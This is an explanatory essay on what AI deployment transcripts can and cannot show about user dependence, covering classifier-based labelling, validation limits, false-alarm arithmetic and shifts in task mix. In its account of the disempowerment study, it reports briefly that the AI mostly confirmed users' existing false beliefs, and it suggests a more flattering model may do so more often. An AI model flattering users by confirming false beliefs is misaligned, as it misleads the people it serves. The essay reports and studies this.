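# What deployment transcripts can and cannot reveal about user dependence on AI

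## What transcripts record and what dependence means

A deployment transcript is the stored record of a real user's session with an AI product. It contains the messages on both sides and, if the product is an agent that can act on a computer, the actions it took. AI companies hold millions of these records. Their staff, and to a lesser extent outside researchers, analyse them to learn how people use AI. They sometimes draw conclusions about the users themselves, such as that they rely on AI too much, are losing skills to it, have grown attached to it, or are delegating work sensibly. But each of these conclusions depends partly on what happens outside the product, which the transcript doesn't record.

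Suppose a customer service worker pastes an angry complaint into a chatbot and asks for a finished reply. The model writes four paragraphs. Nineteen seconds later she types "perfect" and closes the window.

The same few lines of text fit several different accounts of her use of the chatbot. She may have sent a draft that promised a refund her company does not give. She may have written such replies unaided for years and lost the ability. She may equally have answered two hundred complaints like this one, seen at a glance that the draft was sound, and moved on to more useful work. Or she may have come to dread messages from angry strangers, and would have been distressed by the complaint if the chatbot had been down. Some of these accounts could be true together. For example, she could be delegating well today and losing a skill over the year.

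### Four claims and the facts they need

Reliance means basing what one does on the AI's output or actions, whether or not that is wise. Overreliance is narrower: accepting output that is wrong, or using the AI beyond what it can do well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as behavior, distinct from a feeling of trust. A programmer who accepts code with a security hole has overrelied, even if she felt wary of it. Identifying overreliance therefore depends on knowing whether the output was wrong, which for the email means checking the draft against a refund policy that may not appear in the chat.

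Even if the draft is wrong, it is unclear whether the AI caused the woman's mistake, because she might have made it alone. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that counting how often people accept the AI's answer cannot separate those who deferred to it from those who already agreed. Experimenters avoid this problem by recording each person's own answer first. They then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, or measure how far they move towards it. For example, someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Transcripts rarely contain that first answer, and the woman's does not, because she never wrote a draft of her own.

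Skill loss means that a person can do less without the AI than they could before using it, or than they could have done had they not used it. The second comparison matters for learners, because a student's writing may improve over a year of heavy AI use and still end up worse than it would have been. Showing either kind of loss requires measuring performance without the AI, as trials of unaided skill do. Skill loss can occur without any errors in the work, since someone could accept only excellent drafts for three years and then be unable to write one unaided.

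Healthy delegation means handing over work by choice, with good results, while keeping the ability to check it or take it back where that matters. To judge whether the woman's delegation was healthy, an observer would have to know how the customer responded, perhaps weeks later, and whether she could still spot a bad draft. Keeping that ability matters more for some tasks than for others. Ibrahim and colleagues say that losing speed at mental arithmetic because of calculators is arguably a minor worry, since the tool is reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They think language models are a harder case because they are less reliable and the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning, are much broader.

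Emotional dependence means needing the AI for comfort or daily functioning, and feeling distress when it is unavailable. The evidence for it is in the person's state of mind and their life outside the chat. A long, affectionate transcript could come from someone with close friends and a busy life. Transcripts also miss the distress as it happens, because the product records nothing while the person cannot reach it.

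In ordinary speech, "dependence" covers all of this. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 chatbot users in the United States aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI. Existing questionnaires did not classify those 74 as dependent. Participants took dependence to mean constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and they described feeling that their abilities were withering. Managing their feelings ranked much lower, with a median answer of 2 on a five-point scale among those who called themselves dependent and 1 among everyone else. A researcher who searches transcripts for statements like "I'm so dependent on you" will therefore collect a good deal of delegation and some worry about skills, along with any emotional dependence.

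### What a transcript holds and what it lacks

A transcript contains the user's request and any material they pasted in, the model's replies, the changes the user asked for, and the time of each message. When the model works as an agent, the transcript also contains the user's approvals and refusals of particular actions. Users also make statements about themselves, such as "I used to be able to do this".

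These details can correct what people remember. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 exported chat histories. The two agreed fairly well on how much people used ChatGPT, but not on how they used it. Short paragraphs were the typical prompt 54 percentage points more often in the survey answers than in the histories, which were full of one-line prompts. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with the two that people reported. Voncken did not match each person's answers to their own history, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups.

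*RealCompanion* (2026) draws on the chats of ten people with AI companions, which are chatbots built for friendship or romance. The companion started the exchange on 217 of the 430 days of contact, and treating daily contact as a sign of the person's need would count those days too.

The first thing missing from a transcript is what the user did with the output. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT histories from 408 people who do paid online studies, by time, with the platform's records of 712,930 study submissions. They identified 7,100 of the submissions, or 1%, as assisted by ChatGPT. Even with both records, they could not verify whether a worker had put ChatGPT's answer into the submission.

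Transcripts from one AI service also leave out the other tools people use. In the same study, 76.5% of the donors said they used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. Chat logs also don't show when users could turn to a colleague or a textbook.

Tasks done without AI are easier to overlook because they leave no trace in transcripts. Some 68% of the workers whom Sehgal and colleagues observed had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only one submission in a hundred involved its help. The researchers could calculate that second figure because the platform's records included the 705,830 submissions in which they found no ChatGPT help. The woman with the complaint may write thirty emails a day and ask for help with one. Her transcripts would look the same if she wrote only one email a day and asked for help with it.

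Her ability before she started using the chatbot and her ability now are also missing, and more logging inside the product would not supply them. Some of the other gaps are easier to close. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants installed a browser extension that detected when email activity followed a related AI chat and then prompted them to reflect on it. That is close to what is needed in the customer-service example, though the study had eight participants and ran for two weeks.

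### Where transcripts come from

The companies that run chatbots own much of the data from real use (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026). Their logs come closest to covering everyone who uses a product, and they can follow an account over time. Employees do not have to read the chats to study them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic in which AI models process the conversations and report only aggregated patterns. The team applied it to a million conversations with Claude. Company logs are skewed towards people who chose that product, and outsiders cannot examine the skew. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, object that companies publish summary statistics which nobody else can re-analyse. Readers therefore cannot check whether a different definition of "reliance" would have reversed a finding.

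European law may allow some access to the logs. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November as the deadline to comply, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists data access among the new duties. However, these duties apply to the search function, and *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) stresses that the designation excludes the conversational part of ChatGPT. Most of the conversations relevant to dependence probably fall in that part.

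WildChat is the best-known public collection. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free chatbots running on OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and asked users to agree twice to the publication of their chats. The first release held about a million conversations. Each includes the time, the user's country and state, browser details and a scrambled version of the internet address. Zhao and colleagues warned that their users probably came disproportionately from the IT community and that anonymity may have attracted people with something to hide. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that some users may have come because they had little money or lived where ChatGPT is banned, but still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset.

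In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured the skew by comparing a later, larger release of WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, which they could access because one of them works at the company. Among the least active users of each, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. They also found many near-identical prompts in the later months that looked like automated use, so they excluded that period. A worse problem for studying skill loss and emotional dependence, which happen to individual people, is that WildChat has no accounts. Researchers instead treat a scrambled internet address as a person, although a family can share one address and a single phone can use several.

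The remaining source is users themselves, who can export their histories and donate them. Any research team with ethics approval and some money can collect these. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses 138,231 conversations donated by 300 people in the United States and four European countries, some dating back to December 2022. The study accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded light users and people who soon stopped.

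Refusals shrink the sample further. In the survey behind *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), 167 of 303 users of companion apps agreed to donate, and 130 supplied more than screenshots. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that stigma discourages people from sharing their chats. If shame is strongest among the people who depend most on a companion, donated histories will understate emotional dependence. An entry rule that favours heavy users has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

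Donation adds long individual histories. About 95% of WildChat's users appear in a single conversation, and only 837 out of 2.6 million would have met Karnam and colleagues' entry rule. Their donors had been active for 714 days on average, more than twice as long as a sample of those 837 and long enough to see habits change. Using a classifier (a model instructed to read a transcript and assign it a label), they found that the share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% in spring 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Once a month is a low threshold, though. As a share of each donor's messages, companion use rose from 5.7% to 9.1%.

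Karnam and colleagues also tracked the variety of each donor's topics using the Shannon index, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of conversations on each topic. The index rose from about 1.0 to 1.7, roughly equivalent to going from chats split evenly among three topics to chats split evenly among five or six. This variety is weak evidence of how dependent users become, although they suggest it may be an indicator. A person who now asks about recipes, tax and a rash has found more uses for the product, but the index doesn't measure whether they accepted a wrong answer, lost a skill or felt distress. People who chat more will also tend to cover more topics.

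### Describing, predicting and showing a cause

A descriptive claim is about what happened in a set of transcripts, for example that companion use rose from 5.7% to 9.1% of messages. It can be wrong if the labels are poor or the sample is unrepresentative, but it needs no evidence beyond the transcripts.

A predictive claim is that one thing helps forecast another in people not yet studied. Predictive claims about dependence are usually about an offline outcome, meaning anything that happens outside the product, such as an exam score or a decision. Suppose a company tests its users' unaided writing and finds that 30% of those who mostly ask for finished emails fail, compared with 15% of the rest. It could sensibly use this difference to decide which users to offer writing practice.

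The stronger, causal claim is that the same people would have written better had they used the AI differently, or not at all. What they would have done, or been able to do, without it is the counterfactual, which can't be observed directly. The effect on a person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), her score with the AI habit minus her score without it, and we can observe only one of the two. The invented 15-point gap could arise entirely because weak writers ask for finished emails. In that case the prediction would still be good, but taking the feature away would improve nobody's writing.

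Published findings often fall between these levels. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers whose daily ChatGPT use was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of AI help on a given submission. Part of this association may arise because getting help with a study is itself ChatGPT use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied histories from 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The proportion of conversations in which users shared feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The researchers say they cannot tell whether people had learned that personal context gets better answers or whether newer models drew more of it out. Their classifier also overuses this label, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

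A single verb, such as "fosters", can turn a correlation in transcripts into a causal claim. Karnam and colleagues found that conversations in which the user took up a suggestion from the model grew longer after the release of GPT-4o, and concluded that this correlation "suggests that successful steering fosters deeper and more extended interactions". But they counted a conversation as steered if the user followed even one suggestion anywhere in it, so longer conversations would be more likely to count as steered even if steering had no effect on length. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges. If each exchange independently had that chance, 33% of two-exchange conversations would count as steered, and 87% of ten-exchange ones.

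## Turning conversations into labels and rates

To report that one conversation in 2,500 shows severe dependency, researchers have to label conversations and count the labels. Language models do nearly all of this work when the conversations come from company logs.

### How Clio works

The method goes back to Clio, a system Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic. It starts with a random sample of conversations. A model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Other attributes, such as the number of messages, only need counting. Tamkin and colleagues call each attribute a facet.

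Next, the software turns the answers to one question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. A model then reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and short summary. There may be thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. An analyst could start at "business writing" and work down to "replies to customer complaints".

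Analysts see the clusters rather than the conversations themselves. The models have instructions to leave out private details, the software drops any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes summaries that still contain something private. These protections make labelling errors harder to find, because an analyst who doubts a label can't simply open the conversation to check it.

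To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations. This accuracy score doesn't apply to labels about dependence, because the text of a conversation usually makes its topic clear but not whether the user depends on the AI. *CALLIOPE* (2026) describes a newer system, which was tested by showing a model several summaries from one cluster and one from elsewhere, and asking it to pick the one that didn't belong. Passing this test shows that the clusters are coherent, but a coherent cluster can still have the wrong label.

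Outside researchers can now use Clio too. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that Anthropic has renamed it Anthropic Insights and presented a pilot programme for external studies in August 2026. They object that the tool's privacy protections carry no formal guarantee. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford used the tool to study 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. They wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and they received statistics on 891 clusters.

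To check their 17 facets, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations for each facet by hand and compared their labels with a model's. Agreement was 56% at first, and they rewrote the model's instructions until it reached 100% on the same conversations. This is a reasonable way to improve a prompt, but the final score is weak evidence that the prompt works on other conversations. Even if the model had labelled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still be about one in four.

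They also checked that each facet spread conversations across its categories, using a measure that is highest when all categories are equally common. Labels assigned at random would score close to that maximum. On three of the scales, the model tended to give the middle value, 3 out of 5, so the team changed those scales to 1 to 6. This was sensible, but it shows that the share of conversations scoring "high" depends partly on how the researchers designed the scale.

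### "Who's in Charge?"

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study disempowerment. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measures the potential for each kind of harm:

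- Reality distortion potential: the AI might distort the user's picture of the facts, for example by confirming that a neighbour is spying on them.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether they are a good person and accepting the answer.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner during a break-up.

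The study also rates four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: authority projection (treating the AI as a superior), attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability (such as being in a crisis).

The team sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They first screened them with a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and instructed it to exclude conversations that were clearly just tool use, such as debugging code or looking up facts, and to keep anything doubtful. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

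A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on all seven scales as none, mild, moderate or severe, following written instructions that defined each level and gave examples. The team set the boundaries between levels for the distortion potentials by having another model propose cases and ask a researcher how to rate them. Finally, Opus described the behaviour it had found, and the team clustered and summarised these descriptions as in Clio.

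Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all the sampled conversations:

| Label | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
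| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed some form of moderate or severe distortion potential, as did about 5% of those on health. For software development, which made up around 40% of the sample, the rate was below 1%.

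In the clusters on reality distortion, the AI mostly agreed with what users already believed and seldom invented falsehoods. In those on action distortion, it most often wrote a complete script, such as a ready-to-send message to a partner. Users usually asked for this help and rarely pushed back.

Distortion potential was more common where the amplifying factors were more severe. Some of this association may come from the rating instructions, because trusting the AI's judgment over one's own counts as evidence of both value judgment distortion and authority projection. A single sentence from a user can therefore raise both ratings.

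### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" by comparing the AI to a doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about an illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor doesn't disempower anyone. Similarly, a person who sends an AI-written apology may mean what it says.

The team also looked for signs of "actualized" harm in conversations with moderate or severe potential. They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (roughly 720) and actualized action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no actualized value judgment distortion.

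The criteria are strict. To count as actualized action distortion, a user must say that they acted because of the AI and also express regret or otherwise recognise that the action didn't reflect their own judgment. Someone who sends a damaging message and never mentions it again doesn't count. The team therefore thinks the true rates are probably higher than the measured ones. That is plausible, but false positives would inflate the measured rates, and the team had only a handful of real examples for refining these classifiers.

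User ratings are poor evidence of harm. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to regret an action, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief.

Sharma and colleagues warn that their results come from one company's product, that the classifiers make mistakes and that the cluster summaries were not always accurate. They present the rates as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

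### What the "reliance and dependency" label measures

The "reliance and dependency" label is much narrower than reliance as defined earlier. It is based on whether the user can function without the AI and whether they become distressed when it is unavailable, so it is close to emotional dependence.

The classifier's instructions repeatedly distinguish heavy use from dependency: "extensive use alone does not indicate dependency". They also exclude very long conversations on complex tasks and "Using AI extensively for technical tasks (coding, research, learning) without emotional dependence". These exclusions make sense for the study's purpose, because without them the label would mostly apply to programmers who use AI heavily.

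They also mean that the label cannot detect skill loss in coding. Take a programmer who used to find her own bugs and now pastes every error message into the chat. The screening model will probably exclude her conversations as technical work. If one gets through, the classifier is instructed to rate it "none" unless she describes distress or trouble coping without the AI. A remark such as "I can't code without you any more" might be flagged, but it would show how she feels about her skills without measuring them.

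One example in the instructions closely resembles the case of the customer service worker from earlier. A user says that they now run every important email past the AI, and that they spent a whole day worrying after sending one without it. The instructions rate this as mild. The label depends heavily on how much people say about themselves, so the customer service worker, who typed only "perfect", would probably be rated "none" even if she felt the same way.

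Sharma and colleagues did not set out to measure skill loss. They argue that deskilling disempowers people only when they need the lost skill to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on those values. In their view, someone who has GPS is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Readers may disagree about whether losing coding skills is disempowering, but either way, the rate of 1 in 2,500 for severe dependency is not evidence that programmers are keeping their skills.

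### How well the labels match human judgment

To validate the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The paper's main text calls this high agreement and reports only the second figure, as "over 95%".

Agreement within one level is an easy test on a four-level scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would fail only when the human chose "severe".

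The percentages imply that Opus and the human disagreed on 90 of the 350 ratings, and that 77 of these disagreements were by a single level. Many of the study's results count conversations rated moderate or severe. A disagreement between none and mild doesn't affect that count, but one between mild and moderate does, even though it passes the within-one test. The published validation doesn't show how many of the 77 disagreements were between mild and moderate.

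Even a small shift in the boundary between mild and moderate could matter. The study found about 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance and dependency, and a mild rate of 1 in 150 implies about 10,000 mild ones. If a slightly different classifier rated a tenth of the mild cases as moderate, the moderate-or-severe count would rise by about 1,000, or 26%.

The choice of conversations further limits the test. All 50 were in English and came from the set that users had rated, and the team deliberately included extra severe cases. This was a practical way to test the upper levels, since a random 50 would probably have contained no severe dependency. But the sample can't show how often the classifier wrongly flags ordinary conversations. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the classifier had flagged none, its false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 6%. Because there was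 only one rater, we also don't know how often two people would have agreed.

The team tested the screening model on 5,000 rated conversations. It discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. No human checked the discarded conversations, so this figure measures how well the two models agree. The screening model discarded 78% of the rated conversations but 93% of the main sample, so its miss rate in the main sample could be higher or lower than 12%.

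### Why rare labels produce many false alarms

When a behaviour is rare, a classifier that is nearly always right can still be wrong on half of the conversations it flags. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 shows severe dependency, and the classifier detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 true cases and 999 of the other 999,000 conversations. More than half of the 1,899 flags would be mistakes, and the reported rate of 0.19% would be nearly twice the true one.

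Now suppose the company switches to a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The number of flags rises by 53%, even though the users haven't changed. If the company had kept the old classifier and true cases had doubled, flags would have risen by 47%.

| Per million conversations | True cases flagged | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| False-alarm rate doubles | 900 | 1,998 | 2,898 |
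| True cases double | 1,800 | 998 | 2,798 |

Someone who sees only the totals can hardly tell whether severe dependency has doubled or the classifier has become less accurate. Even an unchanged classifier can produce more false alarms if the conversations change, for instance if more people write fiction about characters who can't live without their AI.

Analysts can correct for these errors if they know the error rates. If *p* is the true rate, *d* the share of true cases detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the reported rate is *r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranging gives *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). With *r* = 0.19%, *d* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, the formula gives the true rate of 0.1%. But the correction requires an accurate estimate of *f*. If *f* were really 0.15%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of only about 0.04%.

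The same problem may have affected the authority projection label in *Who's in Charge?*. The label is meant for users who place the AI above themselves, and under the instructions the reverse should be rated "none". But when the team examined 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was users making the AI their subordinate, for example by having it call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this classifier error. It may help explain why severe authority projection was more than twice as common as moderate, while every other label became rarer as severity increased.

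Severe reliance and dependency, at 1 in 2,500 (0.04%), is even more vulnerable to this problem than the worked example. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% would account for half of the flags. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02% would require checking about 15,000 harmless conversations and finding none wrongly flagged.

Checking the flagged conversations directly would be easier. The severe rate implies about 600 of them. If people read a random 200 and agreed with the flag on 120, about 60% of all the flags would be correct. To estimate how many cases the classifier missed, they would also need to read a sample of unflagged conversations, including some that the screening model had discarded. Privacy rules may limit this work to conversations users have agreed to share, which may not be typical.

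### From conversations to people

Even with perfect labels, a rate per conversation would not show how many people are affected. Suppose a product has 1,000 users with 200 conversations each, and 1 conversation in 1,000 is correctly flagged for severe dependency. The 200 flagged conversations could all come from one user, or each could come from a different user.

Suppose 1,000 users have 200 conversations each, and 1 in 1,000 conversations is flagged for severe dependency. The 200 flagged conversations could all belong to one person who shows severe dependency every time they use the product, in which case 0.1% of users are affected. If affected users were flagged in a tenth of their conversations, there would be ten of them with 20 flagged conversations each, or 1% of users. If every conversation had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged, whoever the user was, about 18% of users would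 have at least one flagged conversation (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

These situations call for different responses, even though the rate per conversation is the same in both. If one person in 1,000 is in serious trouble, the company might try to find and help that person. If 18% of users each had a single bad night, it might be better to change how the model responds to anyone in distress.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Reporting this as 76,000 people would be wrong, because some users may account for many of those conversations.

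Random samples of conversations also give more weight to heavy users. Someone with 200 conversations in the sampling period contributes 20 times as many to the pool as someone with 10. If heavy users are more likely to be dependent, the rate per conversation will be higher than the average user's rate. The share of users with at least one flagged conversation also depends on the length of the study, because a user with none this week may have one next month.

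Companies could answer some of these questions without exposing anyone. Clio already counts the accounts behind each cluster so that it can discard clusters with too few. A study could therefore report how many accounts had at least one flagged conversation, and how many had five or more.

Counting accounts would not solve the problem of reading conversations one at a time. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, although dependence usually develops over many. Some examples in their instructions to the classifier describe patterns that span many transcripts. For instance, the classifier can recognise that a user has discussed the same relationship in 15 to 20 conversations over three months only if the user mentions it.

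Over a year, the customer service worker might go from asking the chatbot to check her replies to asking it to write them, and then stop changing what it writes. Each conversation could reasonably be rated "none". Only someone who read the conversations in order would see the change, and even then it could mean that she had lost a skill or that she had learned when to trust the chatbot.

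## Separating changes in users from changes in tasks and products

In a whole-task request, the user asks the AI to do an entire task and gives little further input. The share of conversations that are whole-task requests can fall even while people delegate more of every kind of work they bring. Suppose a company finds that this share was 32% for its chatbot in November and 31% in February. The company can't conclude from these figures alone that people are delegating less.

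The measure can also change when no individual user has changed. Students go on holiday, and their essay questions disappear for a month. Programmers take their work to a separate coding agent. A better model gets an answer right the first time, so a user who would have sent four corrections sends none, and the conversation now looks like a whole-task request. A new default for when an agent must ask permission can change how often people step in. The February conversations may also come from different people.

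### Splitting a change in two

The task mix is the shares of different kinds of task in a body of transcripts. Analysts can separate its effect from changes within each kind of task using a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955:

change in rate = Σ (change in task share × average rate) + Σ (average share × change in rate)

The averages are midpoints between the two periods, and each sum runs over all the kinds of task. The sum of share changes is the mix effect, and the sum of rate changes is the within-task effect. Here are some invented figures that produce the company's result:

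| | Share of use, November | Share of use, February | Whole-task rate, November | Whole-task rate, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| Personal use | 60% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| All conversations | 100% | 100% | 32% | 31% |

Coding lost 20 points of share at an average rate of 52.5%, which lowers the overall rate by 10.5 points. Personal use gained 20 points at an average rate of 22.5%, which raises it by 4.5 points. The mix effect is therefore −6 points. Both rates rose by 5 points, so the within-task effect is +5 points (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 5). The two effects add up to the observed fall of 1 point.

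Using fixed task weights gives the same answer and is easier to explain. Applying November's task shares to February's rates gives 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 25% = 37%, so whole-task requests would have risen from 32% to 37% if the mix of tasks had stayed the same.

Coding's share could have halved without anyone coding less. For example, the chatbot would have the shares in the table if it had 400 coding conversations and 600 personal ones in November, then 400 and 1,600 in February.

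Some analysts use a three-part version of the formula, with a separate "interaction" term for the change that arises because shares and rates move at the same time. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies this version to job postings. In the chatbot example the interaction is zero, because both rates rose equally. Suppose instead that coding's rate had risen from 50% to 70% and the rate for personal use had stayed at 20%. The total would have fallen by 2 points. The three-part version gives a mix effect of −6, a within-task effect of +8 and an interaction of −4. The two-part version divides the interaction equally between the other two effects, giving a mix effect of −8 and a within-task effect of +6. Both versions are correct, but a reader comparing two studies needs to know which one each study used.

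### Holidays, weekends and product launches

Real shifts in task mix can be large. Anthropic's Economic Index reports track how people use Claude. The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), compared conversations from November 2025 with a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026. On Claude.ai, the chat product, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to students in some countries being on winter break that week, and notes that a rise in sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users.

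An analyst who saw only the coursework figures might report that students had begun to rely less on Claude. Comparing February with the previous February would control for the holidays, but a year is long enough for the model, the product and most of the user base to change.

The mix also changes within a week. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day rather than from a single week, as it had before. Personal use made up about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If all other use behaved like coding in the invented example, at November's rates, the share of whole-task requests would drop from 39.5% on Friday to about 35% on Saturday. Some topics vary much more. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A study of how far people defer to AI about money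 would therefore draw on very different conversations in April and May.

Weekend changes in usage are temporary, but work that moves to another product may not come back. Coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. Much of that traffic now comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API between August 2025 and February 2026.

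A user who moves some of her work to another product can appear to delegate less when she is delegating more. Imagine a programmer who has ten chat conversations a week, six about code and four about personal matters. She asks the AI to do the whole task in three of the coding conversations and one of the personal ones, so her whole-task rate is 40%. She then moves her coding to an agent and hands over five of the six jobs completely. If her personal conversations don't change, her rate in the chat logs falls to 25%, although her rate across both products rises to 60%.

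Combining the logs would reveal this, but only if they count tasks the same way. Claude Code breaks a piece of work into smaller API calls, and Anthropic's system labels each call as a separate task. A single job could count once in the chat logs and many times in the API logs.

The June report breaks down a difference in delegation between Anthropic's products. Anthropic had a model rate how much decision-making users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. About a third of the gap arose because people use Claude Code to produce different kinds of output. The rest arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the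 median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

The products also tend to run on different models. Opus, the most capable class of model in the comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the others. But among sessions on the mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the choice of model doesn't explain the whole gap. We still can't tell how much the same person would change if she switched products. People who write blog posts in a coding agent are probably unusual, and they may have their notes and instructions ready before they start.

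Improvements in the model are harder to separate from changes in users. The November sample in the March report came from just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and the February sample coincided with the release of Opus 4.6. A better model can raise the whole-task rate for every kind of task, and the formula would count the whole increase as a within-task effect. Comparing people who used the same model in both periods would help, but people who stay with an old model after a new one is released may not be typical either.

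### A rise in user-rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues faced these problems when they looked for a trend in disempowerment. Their main sample covered one week, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so they used user-rated conversations, which the company keeps for longer. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 42,900 from each full month, and applied the same classifiers to all of them.

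Moderate or severe distortion potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025. The amplifying factors also became more common. Vulnerability rose the most, and by November 2025 the classifier rated about 4% of the conversations as showing moderate vulnerability. Actualized reality distortion, a sign that harm had occurred, instead rose to about 1% of rated conversations in August and then partly fell back.

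The change in task mix alone would have raised the overall rate of distortion potential. Software development, where distortion potential is rare, made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, and the six subject areas with the highest rates all grew. But Sharma and colleagues found that the rates also rose within those six areas, so the change in subjects cannot explain the whole rise, though it could explain a substantial part of it.

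Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharp increase, which suggests that the change in model contributed to it. A more flattering model could plausibly confirm more false beliefs. However, the rates climbed over several months, and a new model alone should have raised them suddenly. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a release might also affect the rates indirectly, by changing who uses Claude and how.

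They could not separate several explanations for the rise in vulnerability:

- Users may really have become more vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues think this unlikely, because they see no reason for vulnerability in the population to follow such a clear trend.
- People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. The same user, in the same state, would then receive a higher rating.
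- Different people may have been giving the ratings.

Ratings could also become less representative because the model improved. If people often press thumbs down when code fails to run, they will rate fewer coding conversations as the model gets better at coding. Conversations about personal crises would then make up a larger share of the rated sample, even if they were no more common.

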